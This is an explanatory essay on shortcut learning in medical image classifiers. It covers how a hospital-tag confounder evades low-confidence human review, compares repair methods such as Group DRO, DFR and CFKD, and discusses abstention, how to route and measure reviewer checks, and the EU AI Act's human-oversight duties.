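The network is usually confident when the tag causes an error, because the tag was nearly always right in training. Many organisations save time by having people review only low-confidence outputs. Suppose reviewers see the 200 scans with the lowest confidence, which include 15 of the 19 ordinary errors but only four of the 34 caused by the tag. Even perfect reviewers would then correct only 19 of the 53 errors, and 30 of the remaining 34 would be caused by the tag.

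Each error also looks reasonable on its own. Pneumonia is common in old age, so a high score for an 84-year-old seems sensible even if it depends only on how the patient's bones look. The confounder that skews the model's score can mislead the reviewer too. A radiologist who knows that a scan came from the emergency ward has reason to expect illness, and the same information can raise the network's score.

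Finally, the pattern is spread across many cases and often many reviewers. If ten radiologists share the 1,000 scans, each sees about three errors caused by the tag, probably a mix of false positives and false negatives, and two ordinary errors. A radiologist who caught all five would correct five patients' results but still have little reason to suspect the tag.

The Epic sepsis model was in wide use before an outside test exposed its failures. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, as Sánchez points out, and could not judge from them how well the model worked across a population. The model also missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and clinicians had no alert to review in those cases.

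### Reviewing cases and auditing the model

An auditor who sorts the same 1,000 scans by diagnosis and tag will find an error rate of 68% in the two small groups and 2% in the rest. The auditor doesn't need to be better at reading X-rays than the radiologists who checked the scans one at a time. Similarly, an auditor who compared the age-reliant model's scores for patients aged 75 to 79 and 80 to 84 would see a jump that no disease could explain.

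Case review and auditing suit different errors.

| Error | Reviewer of single cases | Auditor of the model |
|---|---|---|
| A drug dose far outside the normal range | Likely to stop it | May overlook it if it is rare |
| A diagnosis that ignores what the patient has just said | Can correct it | Has no record of what the patient said |
| A healthy patient called ill because of a tag | Sees one doubtful scan | Finds a group with a 68% error rate |

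People in both roles catch errors, as they did when they read the asthma rule in the model. Evidence that reviewers miss shortcuts therefore does not show that human oversight fails.

Reviewers' corrections can also provide data for an audit if they are recorded. Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians overrule a system, though this still needs testing. The result depends on how the auditor groups the records. Suppose reviewers correct about half of the tag network's errors and introduce none. They will overrule only about 2% of its "ill" verdicts on tagged scans, compared with more than a quarter of those on untagged scans, so a simple count would make the tag look like a sign of reliability. Grouping the scans by the reviewers' final answer shows the opposite. Among scans they classify as healthy, reviewers will have overruled the network on about 8 of 21 with a tag and 5 of 480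 without one.

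## Choosing between repair, restricted use and human review

Once an audit has confirmed that a model relies on a shortcut, the organisation can repair the model, stop using it where the shortcut fails, have people review its outputs, or switch it off. A good repair corrects every future case without extra work on each one, but it usually requires examples in which the shortcut fails, which are rare in the training data. A restriction can take effect the same day. Human review requires no new training data or access to the model's parameters, so it is still an option for a buyer whose vendor won't retrain the model.

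### How three repair methods work

The simplest repair is to remove the feature, for instance by cropping the tag out of every scan. Cropping can't remove scanner grain, which covers the whole image. Even when a feature can be removed, the network may learn another clue instead, as happened with the knee X-rays. Other methods keep the images as they are and change how the network is trained.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all examples, while group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. Suppose a rule based on the hospital tag has a loss of 0.1 on the 95% of scans where tag and illness agree and 2.0 on the rest, while a rule based on the lungs has a loss of 0.4 in both groups. Ordinary training favours the tag rule because its average loss is 0.195, compared with 0.4 for the lung rule. Group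 DRO favours the lung rule because its highest group loss is 0.4, compared with 2.0 for the tag rule.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. A large network can also memorise a few rare scans, which brings their loss close to zero without the network learning anything about lungs. Developers therefore stop training early and penalise large parameter values.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers already detect the lung shadow and that the last layer gives the tag too much weight. The first hospital's 1,000 scans include 25 untagged ill patients and 25 tagged healthy ones, so a balanced set would have 25 scans from each of the four groups. In that set, half of the ill patients and half of the healthy ones have a tag, so the tag does not predict illness. Ideally,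 the network was not trained on these scans.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates the missing examples. A program edits each training image until the model changes its answer, and an expert judges the result. If the program has only erased the tag from an ill patient's scan, the expert says the patient is still ill, and the developer adds the edited scan to the training data with the label "ill". If the program has erased the lung shadow, the correct answer has changed too, and the developer discards the edit. CFKD needs no group labels and can work even if the original data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, but it needs realistic edits and a lot of an expert's time.

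### How well the repairs worked

The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, April 2026) compares these three methods with two that use a concept activation vector, a direction in the network's internal activity that represents the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

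Delzer and Bender used five image datasets: synthetic squares, two sets of celebrity faces, lymph-node tissue and ovarian follicles. For all but the follicles, they made two versions, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images, which developers use to choose a method's settings. Each rare group had only eight training images and two validation images. They trained one biased network on each of the nine versions, applied every method to it, and tested the results on separate images.

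The table averages their results over the nine versions. The methods that need group labels had correct ones.

| Method | Average accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions, but it still left more than a third of the worst group misclassified on average. On one version of the tissue images, average group accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender could not explain CFKD's failure, partly because they could not tell whether the edited tissue images were right.

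The comparison probably makes CFKD look better than it is. Bender helped to develop the method, and the "expert" was a network trained for the same task on balanced data. A team with such a network would use it instead. With four edits per image, a human expert would have had to judge about 4,000 images for most versions.

DFR had to reuse 32 training images, and in most cases the biased network already classified all of them correctly, so DFR had almost no errors to learn from. With 372 follicle images, DFR raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. A hospital that can collect a few hundred new, balanced scans should therefore try DFR first, since it is the quickest of the five methods.

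### When rare cases are too few

Real data seldom come with group labels, so Delzer and Bender also tried to get them from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. SpRAy gave no usable labels for four of the nine versions. In one version of the smiling task, it assigned 30 unsmiling faces to a rare group, but only six belonged there. On some tissue images, it missed the colour difference between hospitals and picked out a black bar that crossed a few pictures.

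Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers usually drew the groups by hand on a chart. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, which an auditor may not. For a visible feature such as a tag, looking at the images is easier. Labelling 1,000 scans at five seconds each takes less than an hour and a half.

It is also hard to tell whether a repair has worked when there are few rare cases. With two validation images in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A repaired network that guesses between two labels in two such groups has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four images right. If a developer tries 20 repair settings that produce only guesses, there is a 72% chance that at least one looks perfect on these groups, assuming the guesses are independent.

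Delzer and Bender had this problem even with the follicles, whose rare groups were larger. The P-ClArC setting that did best on the validation images scored 76.6% on the test images, while another that differed only in how it computed the concept vector would have scored 81.1%. About 100 validation cases per group would reduce the margin of error to ten percentage points. A hospital that can't find close to that many exceptions to its shortcut has little reason to trust a repair, and should restrict the model or switch it off.

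### Repairing a model that many classifiers share

Repairing a foundation model can help every classifier built on it. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) gave ten pathology models extra training to make their embeddings less sensitive to differences in scanners and stains. The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on the newer scale, where 0.5 means that disease and hospital have equal influence. Phikon-v2 improved most, from 0.47 to 0.81. The lymph-node slides in the test came from five hospitals not involved in the fine-tuning.

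Overall performance did not drop. The average score on 63 whole-slide tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, although a few models did slightly worse on other benchmarks.

An easier repair would leave the foundation model alone and adjust its embeddings, for example by subtracting the average difference between two scanners. Filiot and colleagues infer that adjusting the embeddings would remove only part of the problem. In one model, the scanners' effects looked like a simple shift of this kind, but when they examined that model layer by layer, they found that fine-tuning had changed how the model handled scanner differences well before the last layer.

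The researchers work at Waiv, which has released two of the fine-tuned models. Their index describes embeddings and does not test diagnoses at a new hospital. One older model, Phikon, scored only 0.24 on the lymph-node slides after fine-tuning, so the hospital still influenced its embeddings more than the disease did. Anyone who adopts a repaired foundation model also has to refit the classifier built on it and repeat the audit.

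### Restricting use and abstaining

A restriction limits a model to conditions in which it has passed a test, such as specific hospitals, scanners and patient groups. Abstention applies this limit to single cases. When a case falls outside the tested conditions, the model gives no answer and a person decides instead.

Restricting a model's use under a certain condition only works if the software can check that condition before anyone knows the correct answer. The tag network is wrong for 68% of healthy patients with a tag, but the hospital can't make it abstain on those patients because the network is supposed to determine who is healthy. The hospital can keep the network away from sites with different tagging habits. This protects patients at those sites, but not the mismatched patients at the first hospital, such as healthy patients with a tag.

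Software can check the condition for the model that relies on chest drains, since a drain is visible on the X-ray. If the model abstained whenever there was no drain, it would no longer miss half of the untreated collapsed lungs, but it would be nearly useless because doctors already know about the patients who have a drain. The organisation might as well switch a model off if a restriction removes the cases people wanted it for.

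A model that abstains when its confidence is low can avoid errors on blurred scans and other ordinary hard cases, but not the confident errors that a shortcut tends to cause.

### Which outputs reach a reviewer

Suppose a system handles 40,000 cases a month and gets 800 wrong, mostly with high confidence. Reviewers have time for 2,000 cases and correct 40% of the errors they see. If the software sends them the least confident cases, they see 10% of the errors, or 80, and correct 32. If it sends them a subgroup identified in the audit, such as all scans from one ward, they see 70% of the errors, or 560, and correct 224.

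At $5 a review, each corrected error costs about $313 with the first method and $45 with the second.

To compare the other options in the same example, suppose people who decide the subgroup's 2,000 cases without the model are wrong 10% of the time, and a repair would halve the model's errors there.

| Option | Errors left in the 2,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Leave the model as it is | 560 |
| Review its outputs | 336 |
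| Repair it | 280 |
| Have it abstain, so that people decide alone | 200 |
| Repair it and review its outputs | 168 |

These figures assume that reviewers never change a correct output to a wrong one and still catch 40% of the errors after the repair. Review leaves more errors than abstention, although the same people do the work, because reviewers accept wrong answers that many of them would not have given on their own. If people working alone were wrong 20% of the time, abstention would leave 400 errors and review would be the better choice. The organisation therefore has to measure how well its staff do without the model.

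Small technical choices can also change how many outputs reviewers see. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics. Eight versions of the set-up, which differed in details such as the prompt, agreed with human coders about equally often (68.2% to 70.3%). But when Yorke flagged for review every output with a confidence score below 0.99, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the eight versions.

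In the default version, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs. The unflagged outputs were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all outputs, so reviewers would have seen about 240 of the 365 errors. In a version that asked the model to reason step by step, the rule flagged 0.9% of outputs, and reviewers would have seen about six of 378 errors.

The score in the step-by-step version may have come from a point before the model had chosen its answer, so the result does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. Yorke also did not test reviewers, and some of the "errors" may be mistakes by the human coders. But an organisation that changed its prompt and kept its threshold could lose nearly all its review in the same way. It should track the share of outputs flagged and check a random sample of those not flagged.

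Sending reviewers the cases on which the versions disagreed would not have solved the problem, because all eight versions gave the same label to 191 questions that the human coders had labelled differently. Those questions make up more than half of the default version's errors.

### Making review work and measuring it

The trials of reviewers suggest ways to improve the 40% catch rate in the example, although most of the trials did not test these measures directly.

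Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the model's output, as the intensive-care physicians did, so that a large difference stands out. This takes about as long as deciding without the model, so it is better suited to the subgroup the audit identified than to every case. The recorded judgements also show how accurate reviewers are on their own, which the organisation needs to know to choose between review and abstention.

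The organisation can measure the catch rate by adding outputs it knows to be wrong to the normal queue and counting how many the reviewers correct. If they correct 40 of 100, the catch rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The planted errors should resemble the ones the audit found. Reviewers will easily notice a chest scan labelled as a broken leg, but that is weak evidence that they would question a confident "ill" on a healthy patient's tagged scan.

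Planted errors should also be uncommon, because reviewers who know that one in five outputs is wrong will probably check more carefully than usual. The software must withdraw each planted error before anybody acts on it. Including outputs known to be correct shows how often reviewers wrongly change them.

The catch rate also depends on the time allowed for each case. At five minutes each, 2,000 reviews a month take about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. If the organisation pays for only half those hours, reviewers have two and a half minutes per case, and a catch rate measured at five minutes no longer applies.

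Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the model without being penalized. If accepting an output takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification and a manager's signature, busy reviewers will accept more errors. Asking for a short reason in both cases removes some of the incentive to accept.

The software should log the reviewer's first judgement, the model's output, the final decision and, once it is known, the correct answer. The organisation can then count how often reviewers corrected an error and how often they introduced one. If a reviewer has changed nothing in 500 cases, either the model was right every time or the reviewer isn't checking, and the organisation can find out which by planting errors for the reviewer to catch.

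### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. Article 14 requires providers, the organisations that develop these systems or put their names on them, to design them for effective oversight. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

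- understand what it can and cannot do, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly

Yorke notes that the article also covers overriding the system and intervening in its operation. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to give its overseers competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that two people must separately confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

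Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since warned and trained reviewers still followed wrong advice in the trials. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises the Act's focus on providers, because design and working context can cause the bias too. For example, a hospital decides how long a radiologist has for each scan, whatever warnings the provider puts in the manual.

Compliance is also hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. Yorke examined 37 UK and EU documents and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to organisations. One UK framework does recommend testing whether non-technical users can spot invented, biased or off-topic outputs, which is similar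 to planting errors.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the three examples above, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them by amending the Act in July 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 14 and 26. The new date for Annex III uses is 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, it is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. A chest-scan classifier sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

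One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that organisations could follow to show compliance. By October 2026, only one was available, on quality management. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment mainly gave organisations more time without solving the underlying problem, which in Raposo's view is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

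### Can required oversight make a flawed system acceptable?

Ben Green made a different criticism in 2022, arguing that requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. As Yorke notes, Green argued that such policies often make assumptions about reviewers' abilities that need evidence. The requirement provides reassurance but no protection if those assumptions are wrong.

In the invented example, an organisation that sends low-confidence cases to reviewers can truthfully say that trained staff check its uncertain outputs, while 768 of its 800 monthly errors go uncorrected. That statement might persuade a regulator to accept a system it would otherwise have rejected. When an error does harm, the organisation can also blame the reviewer who approved the output.

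If human review misses errors, that is a reason to measure it rather than abandon it. Dropping the review requirement would not make the model more accurate, and reviewers who see the right cases correct 224 errors a month. Before accepting review as a safeguard, a regulator could ask what share of errors reaches reviewers, how many of those they correct, and whether people would do better without the model.

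I find this reply convincing for systems whose main problem is wrong outputs.
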